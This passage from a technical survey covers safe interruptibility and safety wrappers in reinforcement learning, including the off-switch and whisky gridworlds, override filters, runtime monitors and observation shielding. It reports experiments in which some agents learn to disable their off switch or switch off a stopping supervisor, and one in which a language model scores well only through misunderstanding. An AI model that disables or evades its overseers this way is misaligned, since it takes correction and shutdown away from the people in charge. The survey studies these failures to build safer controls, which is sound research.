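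*Direct reward maximisation* tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn the most. Evolution strategies work this way. The objective is

max over π of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The rewards come from executed actions, so the objective favours the policy that earns the highest return with the overrides in place. If avoiding or disabling an override raises the return, the objective favours doing so. Langlois and Everitt found that some learners come to satisfy a supervisor's check without behaving well elsewhere.

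The other three algorithms keep a table with a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. After each step, they move one entry toward a target:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) ← Q(sₜ, aₜ) + α · [ target − Q(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The learning rate α sets the size of the update, and aₜ is the action executed, even if the agent chose a different one. The algorithms differ only in their targets.

| Algorithm | Target | Action used to value the next state |
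|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(sₜ₊₁, a′) | The one with the highest value |
| Virtual Sarsa | r + γ · Q(sₜ₊₁, a′) | One drawn from the chosen policy |
| Empirical Sarsa | r + γ · Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) | The one executed next |

The Q-learning target does not depend on P_A. Once the environment has executed aₜ, the reward and next state are the same whether the agent or a supervisor picked it, and the target's maximum covers every action, including those a supervisor would block. The table of Q-values therefore converges to the values for an environment without overrides. Virtual Sarsa, which corresponds to Orseau and Armstrong's modified Sarsa, converges to the same table because it draws a′ from the agent's own policy, which gradually comes to pick the highest-valued action. In empirical Sarsa, aₜ₊₁ comes from the executed policy, so the value of reaching a state reflects what the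 supervisor does there.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step and gains 50 at its goal. It is about to enter a cell where a supervisor stops it half the time. If it gets through, it earns 45 over the five remaining steps. If stopped, it loses 95. Without discounting, Q-learning's target for entering the cell is −1 + 45 = 44, and so is virtual Sarsa's if the policy heads for the goal. Empirical Sarsa's target is 44 when the robot gets through and −96 when it is stopped. The average is −26, so empirical Sarsa will take any detour worth more than −26.

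Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides of later actions but assumes that the action it is about to choose will be executed. As a result, it may have no stable policy. In a counterexample by Langlois and Everitt, action 1 ends the episode with a reward of 2, action 2 ends it with −2, and action 3 earns 1 and lets the agent choose again. The supervisor replaces action 3 with action 2 only if the policy is certain to choose action 3. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always picks action 1 finds that action 3 is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so it should switch. Once it always picks action 3, that action is worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so it should switch back. A policy that mixes actions 1 and 3 is also unstable, because action 3 is then still worth more than action 1. Langlois and Everitt prove that empirical Sarsa converges if a consistent solution exists.

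All three convergence proofs require the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often, which a strict shield prevents. If a shield always blocks the move into lava, the table entry for that move never changes from its starting value. If that value is high, the agent will keep choosing the move for as long as it runs. The proofs therefore apply better to a supervisor who intervenes often but not always than to a shield that never makes an exception.

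### The off switch and the whisky

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) designed two small grid worlds that test for opposite failings. In the *off-switch* grid, the agent must pass through a corridor to reach a goal worth 50 points, and it loses 1 point with every step. One cell in the corridor has a 50 percent chance of holding the agent until the episode ends at step 100. Stepping on a button elsewhere disables this mechanism. The direct route takes 8 steps and the route via the button takes 12, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026). The button route therefore earns 38 points, while the direct route earns 42 if the agent gets through and −100 if it is held, an average of −29. An agent that maximizes expected reward will press the button, but the designers want it to take the direct route.

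In the *whisky* grid, a flask lies between the agent and a gold coin worth 50 points. Drinking the whisky earns 5 points, but afterwards 90 percent of the agent's actions are random, so it takes much longer to reach the gold. The agent should account for this effect and walk around the flask.

Langlois and Everitt ran all four algorithms on both grids, using an evolution strategy for direct reward maximisation. They added a cell to the off-switch grid that always holds an interrupted agent, so that interruptions would depend only on the current state. They also shrank the whisky grid to four cells by two. Random moves do less harm on a smaller grid, so they made most random moves lead away from the goal. They trained each algorithm at least ten times, for at least 10 million steps per run. The table shows which way the trained policy was most likely to turn at its first opportunity.

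| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm behaved well in both grids. Q-learning ignores changes to the agent's actions, so it leaves the button alone and drinks the whisky. It values the corridor as if the agent always got through, which makes the button a pointless detour of four steps. It values the whisky as if the agent could walk straight to the gold afterwards, which makes drinking it worth 5 extra points.

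Leike and colleagues had attributed this difference to whether an algorithm is *on-policy*, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following, or *off-policy*, like Q-learning. Virtual Sarsa contradicts that explanation, since it is on-policy and still ignores overrides. It was also the least stable of the four algorithms, and in the off-switch grid, individual runs switched back and forth between the two strategies during training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the fixed learning rate, which they used there because learning was too slow with the decreasing rate that their proofs assume.

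### Treating some overrides as part of the environment

Langlois and Everitt's remedy is to choose which action the algorithm records. If it records the executed action, Q-learning ignores the override. If it records the chosen action, the override becomes part of how the environment responds:

P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ P_A(b | a, s) · P(s′ | s, b)

The sum runs over the actions b that might be executed when the agent chooses a. A Q-learning agent that has drunk the whisky would then find that choosing "right" rarely moves it right and learn to avoid the flask. The same algorithm should behave well in both grids if executed actions are recorded in one and chosen actions in the other, though Langlois and Everitt report no experiment that tests this.

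Oh and colleagues base their optimality theorem on a filtered decision process, which is the same construction with a safety filter overriding the actions.

The remedy works only if the override depends solely on the state and the agent's choice there. If a supervisor also examines the rest of the policy, the same choice in the same state can have different results as the policy changes elsewhere, and no fixed P′ describes them. The designer also has to know in advance which changes the agent should learn from. A program can easily log an operator's stop signal, but it may have no record that a worn motor executed a different action from the one commanded.

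Designers of permanent filters disagree about which action to record. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), recommends training the critic on the executed action, to avoid crediting the wrong action. Zhang and colleagues update their policy with the probability of the *proposed* action and the return from the filtered run, so that the policy adapts to interventions. Their choice makes sense if the filter stays on, but if it is removed after training, the agent may have come to depend on it.

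Another possibility is to hide the interruption from the agent. In a simulation in *Enter the Matrix* (2017), an agent earned reward for staying on a blue cell, and an operator could press a button to move it away. With an ordinary button, the agent learned to leave the cell, disable the button and return, earning a total reward of 9,945, slightly below the maximum. With a modified button, the agent's observations during an interruption showed it still on the blue cell, and it learned to stay there. The false observations did no harm because the agent was not in control at the time. The observations would have to match the true state again before the agent regained control, or it would choose actions for a position it had already left.

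### From tables to neural networks

A table stores each value separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for many states, so learning from an override in one state can change its values for other states. The convergence proofs do not cover this effect.

Leike and colleagues had already tried two neural-network agents on their grids, A2C and Rainbow, an extended version of deep Q-learning. They trained each agent for a million steps with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow did not. In the whisky grid, Rainbow drank the whisky, but a version with Sarsa's target did not. The theory for tabular algorithms predicts this pattern.

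However, the pattern depended on two details of the program. Rainbow left the off switch alone only after the researchers changed the code to record the executed action. They also removed *n-step returns*, a standard part of Rainbow, because with n = 3 the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. An n-step target adds up several rewards before it consults the value estimates:

rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + γ³ · maxₐ′ Q(sₜ₊₃, a′)

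The second and third rewards depend on the actions actually executed, so the learning target includes the effect of an override. This helped in the whisky grid, but for the same reason an unmodified Rainbow agent might learn to disable the off switch. A designer therefore cannot assume that every form of Q-learning ignores overrides.

The theory covers methods that adjust the policy directly, such as A2C and PPO, even less well. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether these methods are easy to make safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested one of them, REINFORCE, on a task with three actions that earned 1, 0 and −1. A wrapper inverted the agent's preferences by executing an action more often the less probability the policy gave it. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa always chose the best action and therefore averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to favour the worst action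 and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices almost equally between the two better actions and averaged −0.54. It neither ignored the wrapper nor adapted to it successfully, and Langlois and Everitt leave a full account of its behaviour to future work.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving overridden steps out of the training data can introduce a bias of its own. If a designer deletes every step into and out of a certain state, for instance, the agent will learn that the state is unreachable. Deletion does work in a case studied by *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). When several agents learn at the same time, interrupting one changes the rewards that the others receive for the same actions. The paper proves that, under its model of interruptions, removing the affected observations makes the agents safely interruptible again. *Safe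 Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) notes that steps overridden by a safety filter already give the agent little information about how to avoid the next intervention, and deleting them leaves it with even less.

### Tests with neural networks in 2026

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) extended the modified-action process to agents that cannot see the true state. A simulated drone had to cross an area with ten other aircraft, using intermittent and noisy sensor data. Its PPO policy used a *recurrent* network, which carries memory from one step to the next. A policy without memory succeeded about 10 percent of the time, even with only three other aircraft.

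During training, a supervisor sometimes took over for up to two seconds. PPO normally makes an action more likely if it had a better outcome than the critic predicted. Conrad and colleagues set this difference to zero on overridden steps, so that the policy would not get credit for an action it had not taken. But the critic still learned from those steps, and the difference calculated for earlier actions still included what happened during the override. In that respect the method resembles empirical Sarsa, which ignores an override of the present action but can adapt to later ones.

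The researchers then simulated pairs of flights with the same starting conditions and random seed, one with an override and one without. They excluded collisions during the override or within 1.5 seconds of its end, because the supervisor might be responsible for those. In 15 percent of pairs, only the overridden drone later collided. In 23 percent, the overridden drone failed a mission that the other completed.

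Part of the cause was the network's memory, which kept updating while the supervisor flew. When the researchers copied the memory from an overridden flight into an undisturbed one, leaving the drone's position unchanged, collisions rose by 4.6 percent. Long overrides did more damage than repeated short ones. A single 20-step override made about 48 percent of pairs lose a mission, compared with about 30 percent for four 5-step overrides. Erasing the memory when the drone regained control made collisions more frequent, because it also erased useful information about the traffic.

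Telling the network about the override helped. Conrad and colleagues added two inputs, the action the policy had last proposed and a flag showing whether a supervisor had replaced it, and tested three ways of connecting them to the network's memory. Collisions after an override fell from 15 percent to between 4 and 6 percent, and lost missions from 23 percent to between 7 and 14 percent. In 40 flights per network with a human operator, lost missions fell from about 65 percent to between 21 and 25 percent. The study used only one operator and a drone that moved in two dimensions, and the researchers say more training runs would make the results more robust. Still, the experiment exposes a risk that the proofs for tabular algorithms leave out, which is that an agent with no incentive to resist an override may fly badly after it.

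The type of override also affects whether an agent learns to disable its supervisor. In a simulation in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a neural-network agent could switch off its supervisor. When the supervisor stopped the agent, all five training runs in each condition produced agents that frequently switched the supervisor off. The probability of this rounded to 0.00 when the supervisor corrected the agent's actions instead. Being stopped interrupts the agent's reward, which gives it an incentive to remove the supervisor, while a correction probably reduces its reward much less.

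*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues change the reward instead of the update rule. They train deep reinforcement-learning agents in grid worlds where pressing a button delays shutdown. Their reward function encourages an agent to make short and long episodes equally likely while collecting as many coins as it can in each. Such an agent would have no preference for staying switched on, but it would still sometimes press the button. It is therefore neutral about shutdown in a different sense from a Q-learning agent, which acts as if shutdown will never come.

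A good score in the off-switch grid does not prove that an agent is indifferent to interruption. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models a text version of the grid without explaining its rules. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored about 41 out of a maximum of 42 on the safety measure. In its written reasoning, it mistook the interruption cell for an item to collect, and when the cell stopped it, it concluded that it had picked the item up. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller language models with reinforcement learning, but on other grids, so they did not test whether training would teach a language model to press the button.

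## Experiments comparing ways to override actions

The proofs show that several kinds of wrapper can keep an agent safe, but not which kind an agent learns best with or how the agent behaves if someone later switches the wrapper off. Researchers have studied both questions mostly in simulation, with a few tests on real drones.

### Masking, replacement and projection on the same tasks

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to compare, under equal conditions, three ways of restricting actions. *Masking* is a pre-shield. *Replacement* is a post-shield that substitutes either a random safe action or a backup controller's command. *Projection* is the nearest-command filter described earlier.

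Masking is easy when the agent chooses from a list. For continuous commands, the researchers had to devise their own version, which scales the full range of commands down to the safe range. If commands run from −1 to 1 and the safe ones from −0.2 to 0.2, a proposal of 0.5 becomes 0.1. The two ranges must have the same midpoint, which is a severe restriction. The car near the wall can accelerate by −5 to +5 m/s², but only −5 to 0 is safe. The only safe range centred on 0 is 0 itself, so this mask would allow only zero acceleration.

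The two tasks were to balance a pendulum and to keep a simulated quadrotor hovering at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The quadrotor could move only in a vertical plane. The researchers computed one set of safe states for each task and used it in every wrapper, so differences in the results come from the method of overriding, not from different definitions of safety. They trained agents with TD3, SAC, deep Q-learning and two versions of PPO, one for continuous commands and one for a list of actions, and ran each configuration with ten random seeds.

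No wrapped agent broke the safety rule in either task. The table shows the trained quadrotor agents' average reward (closer to zero is better) and, in brackets, the share of steps on which the wrapper overrode the agent.

| Algorithm | No wrapper | Random replacement | Backup controller | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.26 (5%) | −0.25 (26%) |
| SAC | −0.88 | −0.15 (5%) | −0.21 (17%) | −0.20 (52%) |
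| PPO, continuous | −0.86 | −0.39 (23%) | −0.27 (27%) | −0.31 (47%) |

The unprotected agents in the table had violation rates of 94 to 96 percent. Agents that fail this often have not learned to hover, so they are a weak baseline. With the list version of PPO, the unprotected agent learned the task and earned −0.11 with no recorded violations after training. The same algorithm earned less with the wrappers, between −0.13 and −0.34. The wrappers therefore helped most where the algorithm failed without them.

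Averaged over all five algorithms, random replacement earned more reward than masking or projection and overrode the agent less often than projection did. But results varied widely between algorithms. Masking gave TD3 its best result, −0.16, and continuous PPO its worst result with any wrapper, −0.43.

Projection was also difficult to run because it moves an unsafe command only as far as the boundary of the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues found that this often left few safe commands for the next step, and almost none after several unsafe proposals in a row. Small rounding errors could then make the optimisation problem unsolvable. They advised against projection unless the designer already has a suitable filter, and recommended a backup controller combined with a penalty for overrides as simple and effective. This advice is based on two small balancing tasks and predates the remedies Markgraf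 and colleagues used to improve projection inside the policy.

### What to record after an override

The previous section described a disagreement about whether the agent should learn from the action it proposed or the one the environment executed. Krasowski and colleagues tested both options and two variants. Suppose the car's agent proposes +4, the wrapper executes 0, and the reward is r.

| What the agent learns from | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
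|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | +4 | r |
| Proposed action with penalty | +4 | r minus a penalty |
| Executed action | 0 | r |
| Both | +4, and separately 0 | r minus a penalty for +4, r for 0 |

The best choice depended on the algorithm. These are the quadrotor results for random replacement, again with override rates in brackets.

| Algorithm | Proposed | Proposed with penalty | Executed | Both |
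|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.43 (86%) | −0.36 (41%) |
| PPO, list of actions | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.38 (32%) |
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.18 (7%) | −0.21 (6%) |
| SAC | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.16 (5%) |

PPO performed very badly when only the executed action was recorded, and its wrapper ended up overriding more than four out of five actions. PPO is on-policy, so its updates assume that the recorded actions came from its current policy, but a random replacement may be an action that the policy would almost never choose. The unsafe proposal also goes unrecorded, so nothing discourages the agent from making it again. What was recorded hardly mattered for TD3 and SAC, which can learn from actions whatever their source.

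Averaged over the five algorithms, a fixed penalty for each override was enough to give the highest reward and the fewest overrides, with both replacement and projection. The penalty reduces action aliasing.

This recommendation is weaker than it seemed in 2022, because penalties lowered the return in two tasks in later experiments by Markgraf and colleagues. Krasowski and colleagues had themselves warned that other environments might need more careful tuning, or that an agent might learn to exploit the penalty.

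### Agents that depend on their wrapper

All of these agents kept their wrapper after training. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) examines how agents behave without it. *Run-time assurance* is an aerospace term for a wrapper that monitors a controller and corrects its unsafe commands.

When they reran earlier studies with the original code, they found that some had given only the protected agents easier starting positions, or had tuned the settings only for them. Others had let the simulation continue after a crash, which forced the unprotected agents to learn to recover from crashes that no real vehicle would survive. Once they corrected for these differences, almost all the claimed advantages of the safe methods disappeared.

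In their own experiment, the researchers trained 880 agents with PPO and SAC, using ten random seeds per configuration. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. In the docking tasks, the craft starts at rest 100 to 150 m from its target and has to come within 20 m at no more than 0.2 m/s. The speed limit rises with distance, to about 0.4 m/s at 100 m. The researchers tested each finished policy 100 times, both with and without the wrapper.

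The table shows how often PPO agents succeeded after training with a predictive filter that falls back on a backup controller.

| Task | Penalty for overrides | Success with wrapper | Success without wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two-dimensional docking, many agents came to depend on the filter. An agent can learn to thrust toward the target and leave the braking to the filter, so it does not slow down once the filter is removed. Without the filter, the average return of agents trained with no penalty for overrides fell from 2.0 to −22.4, a drop that only repeated penalties for speeding can explain. Penalizing overrides made dependence less likely, but success still fell from 73 to 46 percent. Recording the executed action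 did not prevent the drop either.

Agents trained with the same settings but different random seeds differed in whether they became dependent on the wrapper. Dependence was more common with PPO than with SAC. A designer who finds that one agent works without its wrapper therefore can't assume that the next one will.

Agents in the three-dimensional task without a penalty failed in a different way. They did badly even with the wrapper, averaging a return of −33.3. Overrides can lower an episode's return by at most 1 point, and a crash lowers it by 1 more, so a return that low suggests that the wrapper was not enforcing the speed limit.

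Hamilton and colleagues judged each configuration by how well its agents performed without the wrapper. Training with no wrapper and penalising violations directly was the most reliable method by that standard. If training has to be safe, they recommend using a wrapper and penalising the agent for overrides. The best type of wrapper switched to a backup controller at the edge of a safe set computed in advance. Because it intervened only at the last moment, it let the agent explore more than filters that make small corrections earlier.

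Their advice suits a designer who trains in a simulator, where crashes are harmless, and wants to remove the wrapper later. It doesn't apply to a robot that keeps its wrapper, because depending on the wrapper does no harm as long as it works. Carr and colleagues later tested another way to remove the protection, which is to phase it out gradually.

In a newer ablation, from *Learning When to Act* (2026), results were better with the wrapper. The policy chooses both a command and how long to wait before the next one, so that the controller communicates less often. Without the wrapper and its penalty, the average wait fell from 0.31 to 0.17 seconds for a pole on a cart and from 0.28 to 0.22 seconds for a quadrotor, and both systems strayed further from their targets. The experiment removed the wrapper and the penalty together, so it is unclear which made the difference.

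### Tests on real quadrotors

The two main comparisons, by Krasowski and colleagues and by Hamilton and colleagues, took place entirely in simulation. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) demonstrated their changes to the training process in a simulator and then flew trained controllers on a real Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor.

At each step, their predictive filter looks for a plan that stays close to the agent's commands, keeps the drone within its limits and ends in a set of states where a backup controller can hold it. The plan must work under every disturbance up to a fixed size. Attaching such a filter only after training can cause chattering, which makes the drone's flight jerky and inefficient. The researchers measured chattering by how quickly the commands change from one step to the next.

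They made three changes to training:

- The filter corrects the agent's commands during training as well as afterwards.
- The agent loses reward in proportion to the squared size of each correction.
- An episode starts only from a state in which the filter can find a safe plan. If a random starting state fails this test, the program draws another.

Penalizing corrections has an advantage over penalizing actual violations because a correction comes before any harm is done, and its size indicates how far the command was from being safe. The third change matters because a drone can start inside its limits but be moving too fast for any filter to keep it there.

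Together, the changes removed violations during training, reduced the experience the agent needed, improved the final flight and reduced chattering. On the real drone, a PPO controller trained without the filter followed its reference path poorly because it had not learned to account for the filter's corrections. A controller trained with the filter and a penalty weight of 1 flew more smoothly and stayed closer to the path. According to Markgraf and colleagues, the hardware tests also confirmed that penalties proportional to the correction tend to work better than fixed penalties or none.

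The flights are evidence that a policy which has learned to work with its filter still does so on a real drone. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also suggest that such a filter could let a drone train safely in the real world from the start, but the flights don't show this.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances* (2024) compares the same two approaches on figure-of-eight flights, in simulation and with a real Crazyflie 2.1. It reports that training usually takes longer with the filter and converges more reliably without it. The longer training time can be consistent with the finding that agents learn from less experience with a filter, because the filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, so training can take fewer steps but more hours.

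### A monitor that stops a robot arm

Filters and shields check every action. Another approach is to leave the policy alone until there is evidence that something has gone wrong, and then stop the robot. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*.

It uses a learned function B that assigns each state a level of danger, so high values are bad, unlike in the barrier functions described earlier. B is never negative, and it is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If its expected value never rises from one step to the next, the probability of staying safe is at least 1 − B(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. A robot that starts at B = 0.05 then has at least a 95 percent chance of staying safe.

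A function learned from data may not meet the last condition, especially after the robot or its surroundings change. The monitor therefore tests the condition during operation. It keeps an evidence score M, which starts at 1, and updates it after every step:

M ← M · (1 + λδ)

Here δ is the change in B, and λ is a bet that the monitor places before it observes the change. The monitor bets more when B has recently been rising and nothing when it has been falling. With λ = 2, a rise of 0.05 multiplies the score M by 1.1. If the condition holds, no betting strategy can make M grow on average, just as none can make money on average in a fair game. The probability that M ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, so an alarm at M = 10 has a false-alarm rate of at most 10 percent per run.

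Cao and colleagues tested the monitor with a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. The researchers introduced six faults, such as rotating the arm's commands by 90 or 180 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force. A run counted as unsafe if the arm moved outside a box-shaped region around its workspace. After an alarm, the program set the motion command to zero and locked the joints. All these trials ran in the LIBERO simulator, although the paper refers to a robot and its brakes.

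In the 180 runs with a fault, the stop reduced the number in which the arm left the box from 83 to 19. In most of those 19, the arm left in under two seconds, too fast for the evidence to build up. To catch more faults in time, the researchers had lowered the alarm threshold to about 3.7 at the start of a run and let it rise to 10 by the end, which raises the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10 to 27 percent. With the threshold held at 10 throughout, the arm left the box in 40 runs.

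An alarm shows that B no longer fits the robot's behaviour, not that the arm is about to leave the box. When the fault was a weak push of 10 newtons, the arm never left the box, yet the monitor raised an alarm in 15 of 30 runs, and the number of completed tasks fell from 12 to 10. Over all faults, the stop also reduced completed tasks only from 12 to 10, because a faulty arm rarely succeeded anyway. To restore performance, the researchers used a few recorded runs to estimate how each fault distorted the arm's movements, then corrected the commands. The arm then completed 101 of the 180 tasks and left the box once.

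Stopping is a reasonable response for a robot arm on a table, but a quadrotor needs a backup controller because it would fall if it stopped its motors.

### From simulation to hardware

A simulated test of a wrapper usually assumes that the wrapper's model is right. Krasowski and colleagues drew disturbances only from the range their wrappers allowed for, so the absence of violations confirms that the programs did what the proof says, but not that a real quadrotor stays within that range. The filter of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also assumes a limit on model error, and a damaged propeller could push the error past it. In the arm experiment, the monitor received 134 exact numbers from the simulator, including the positions of the objects, which a real arm would have to estimate from its cameras.

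Model error affects projection more than some other methods because projection leaves the system at the edge of the safe set, where a small error can cause a violation. Krasowski and colleagues cite an argument by Fisac and colleagues that in uncertain real environments, steering as far from danger as possible is better than making the smallest correction.

Delay is easy to overlook in simulation because the simulated environment normally waits for the wrapper to respond, while a real car keeps moving. At 10 m/s, a car covers 0.8 m during the 83 milliseconds that the interval shield needed per decision, and 4 m during the 0.4 seconds that Banerjee and colleagues' planner needed. The car 20 m from the wall had no distance to spare when coasting, so either delay would make coasting unsafe. Cao and colleagues' monitor needs only 0.43 milliseconds per step, but this excludes the time a real robot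 would take to estimate its state.

Overrides may also be more frequent on a real drone than in simulation, because gusts and sensor errors may push it toward its limits more often. Each correction then puts the policy in a situation it has seldom practised. The override rate also helps show how much of a safety record is due to the policy. The PPO agent that chose actions from a list and was penalised for overrides had an override rate of 0 percent after training, so its clean record is evidence about the policy, since the wrapper almost never intervened.

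Hardware tests avoid these simplifications, but researchers usually run only a few. If n independent trials produce no violation, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the probability of a violation still extends to 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

| Trials without a violation | Upper end of the interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | 52% |
| 30 | 12% |
| 180 | 2.0% |

Five flights without a violation can still show that a wrapper helps. If the unprotected drone broke a limit on half of its flights, it would complete five in a row without a violation only 3 percent of the time. Showing that the risk is below one in a thousand flights takes about 3,700 flights without a violation. Even then, the result holds only for conditions like those of the test, so flights in a calm laboratory can't be used to estimate the risk in wind.

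## Simulation experiments that alter what the agent observes

The wrappers compared in the last section restrict or replace actions. Researchers have also tried altering observations by hiding part of an observation, replacing a suspect one with a prediction, or adding information the agent would otherwise lack.

### The smallest change that satisfies the constraints

Spieker defines the observation mask as an optimisation problem. Given the observed state s, the mask searches for the altered state s′ that solves

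minimise diff(s, s′), over all s′ that satisfy the safety constraints

The function diff measures how far apart two states are. If s already satisfies the constraints, the mask leaves it unchanged. A general-purpose constraint solver can do the search. The programmer can also write the rules directly into the wrapper, which avoids the extra software but makes mistakes more likely.

One of Spieker's test tasks, a card game, makes a good example. The player has to place 98 cards, numbered 2 to 99, on four piles. Two piles rise from 1 and two fall from 100. A card placed on a rising pile must be higher than the top card or exactly 10 lower. On a falling pile, it must be lower than the top card or exactly 10 higher. Suppose the rising piles show 70 and 82, the falling piles show 45 and 31, and the player holds

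12, 38, 50, 60, 64, 75, 86, 93

The 50 and the 64 fit on no pile, while the 60 fits because it is exactly 10 below 70. The constraint is that every visible card must fit somewhere, the mask may replace a card only with an empty slot, and diff counts the changed slots. An empty hand would satisfy the constraint, but the smallest change hides only two cards:

12, 38, –, 60, –, 75, 86, 93

The choice of replacement card depends on how diff is defined. If the mask could display any card and diff measured the change in card value, the closest replacement for the 50 would be a 55, which fits on the falling pile at 45 but is not a card the agent holds.

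### The card game

Spieker's agent observed the four piles and its eight cards, and chose among 32 combinations of card and pile. Its reward was 0.1 for a valid move, −0.1 for an invalid one, and, at the end, the number of cards it had played. Spieker trained a PPO agent with the observation mask, one with an action mask that left only valid moves, one with a wrapper that replaced an invalid move with the valid one closest in value, and one with no wrapper. Each had ten training runs of 50 million frames.

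The action mask did best from the start. The observation mask helped least, though it still did better than no wrapper, and its reward fluctuated sharply around 49 million frames. Spieker attributes the small improvement and the fluctuation to the rules of the game, in which a card often fits on only some of the piles and rarely fits on none.

In the example hand, 9 of the 32 moves are valid. The two hidden cards account for 8 of the 23 invalid moves. The other 15, such as placing the 12 on a rising pile, look as possible to the agent as before, whereas an action mask would remove all 23. The example also comes from late in a game. A card fits nowhere only if it is lower than both rising piles and higher than both falling ones, so hiding such cards changes nothing until both rising piles are higher than both falling piles.

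This explains the small benefit better than it explains the instability. The instability may also arise because an empty slot now has two meanings, though Spieker did not test this. Slots are also empty after the agent plays a card and before it draws another, or when the stack has run out. A nearly empty hand can therefore belong to an agent that has almost won or one that is almost stuck.

### The grid world

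In the second experiment, the agent explored a 32 × 32 grid divided into four rooms. It had to collect 16 different items (a key and a circle in each of eight colours) and then find the exit. It saw only the area around it and a list of the items it had collected. The agent earned 1/16 of a point for each new item. If it collected a duplicate, it lost one point and the episode ended. It earned between 0.2 and 1 point for reaching the exit, depending on how long it took.

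The observation mask showed every duplicate as a wall. The action mask let the agent pick something up only when a new item was directly in front of it. The third wrapper turned the agent to the right whenever it tried to move onto a duplicate.

Over ten training runs, all three wrappers beat the unprotected agent, whose average reward stayed close to the minimum for reaching the exit. The observation mask eventually did best because it works as soon as a duplicate comes into view. The action mask has no effect until the agent stands in front of a duplicate, so the agent can waste many steps walking toward one. The observation mask started more slowly than the action mask because the agent first had to learn that walls are not worth approaching.

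The mask did well here because the danger was an object it could hide. In the card game, the danger was placing a card on the wrong pile, and hiding the card would also have hidden its valid moves. The drone from earlier sections has the same problem if a gap is safe to fly through slowly but not fast. Showing it a false wall would close the gap at every speed, while a shield could block the fast approach and still allow the slow one.

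Even in the grid world, the agent could still walk up to a false wall and collect the duplicate. A mask can make an unsafe action less attractive, but it can't block the action, so a mask alone can't guarantee safety. An agent that explores at random will sometimes take the unsafe action whatever it observes. Spieker's results are reward curves, which don't show how many duplicates the masked agent still collected. Adding a post-shield after the mask would guarantee safety, and the mask should reduce how often the shield has to override the agent, but Spieker tested each wrapper only on its own.

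### Replacing suspect observations with predictions

*Observation shielding* is for cases where the observation may already be false, for instance because an attacker has altered the sensor data, whereas a mask deliberately makes an accurate observation less accurate. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Observation Shielding*, McCalmon, Liu and colleagues (2023) adapted the predictive filter into a wrapper that replaces the observation instead of the command. When a detector finds signs of tampering, the wrapper gives the agent a model's prediction of what it should be observing. The wrapper works with an already trained agent. In simulations of a pendulum, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged walker, they found that when the alterations were large, the wrapper was safer and more efficient than leading methods for making the policy itself robust.

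Much depends on how the detector decides. In an earlier method, from *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017), a model predicts the current camera frame x̂ₜ from earlier frames and the actions the agent has taken. The program runs the policy on both the predicted frame and the received frame xₜ, and raises an alarm if

D(π(x̂ₜ), π(xₜ)) > H

where D measures the difference between the two sets of action probabilities and H is a threshold. After an alarm, the agent acts on the predicted frame. Comparing actions instead of pixels means that the detector ignores specks on the lens as long as they would not change the agent's choice.

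A real but unexpected event can also set off the alarm. If a pedestrian steps into the road, the agent would brake in response to the received frame but not the predicted one. The wrapper would then replace an accurate image with one of an empty road. A higher threshold makes this less likely but lets more tampering go undetected.

Two other methods do not rely on a prediction to choose the action. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) describes a wrapper that tries to clean a suspect observation. The detector in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) predicts the next 16 observations and rewards, then averages the differences between them and the real ones. It does not change the observation, but it can only assess a prediction 16 steps after making it.

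### How prediction errors build up

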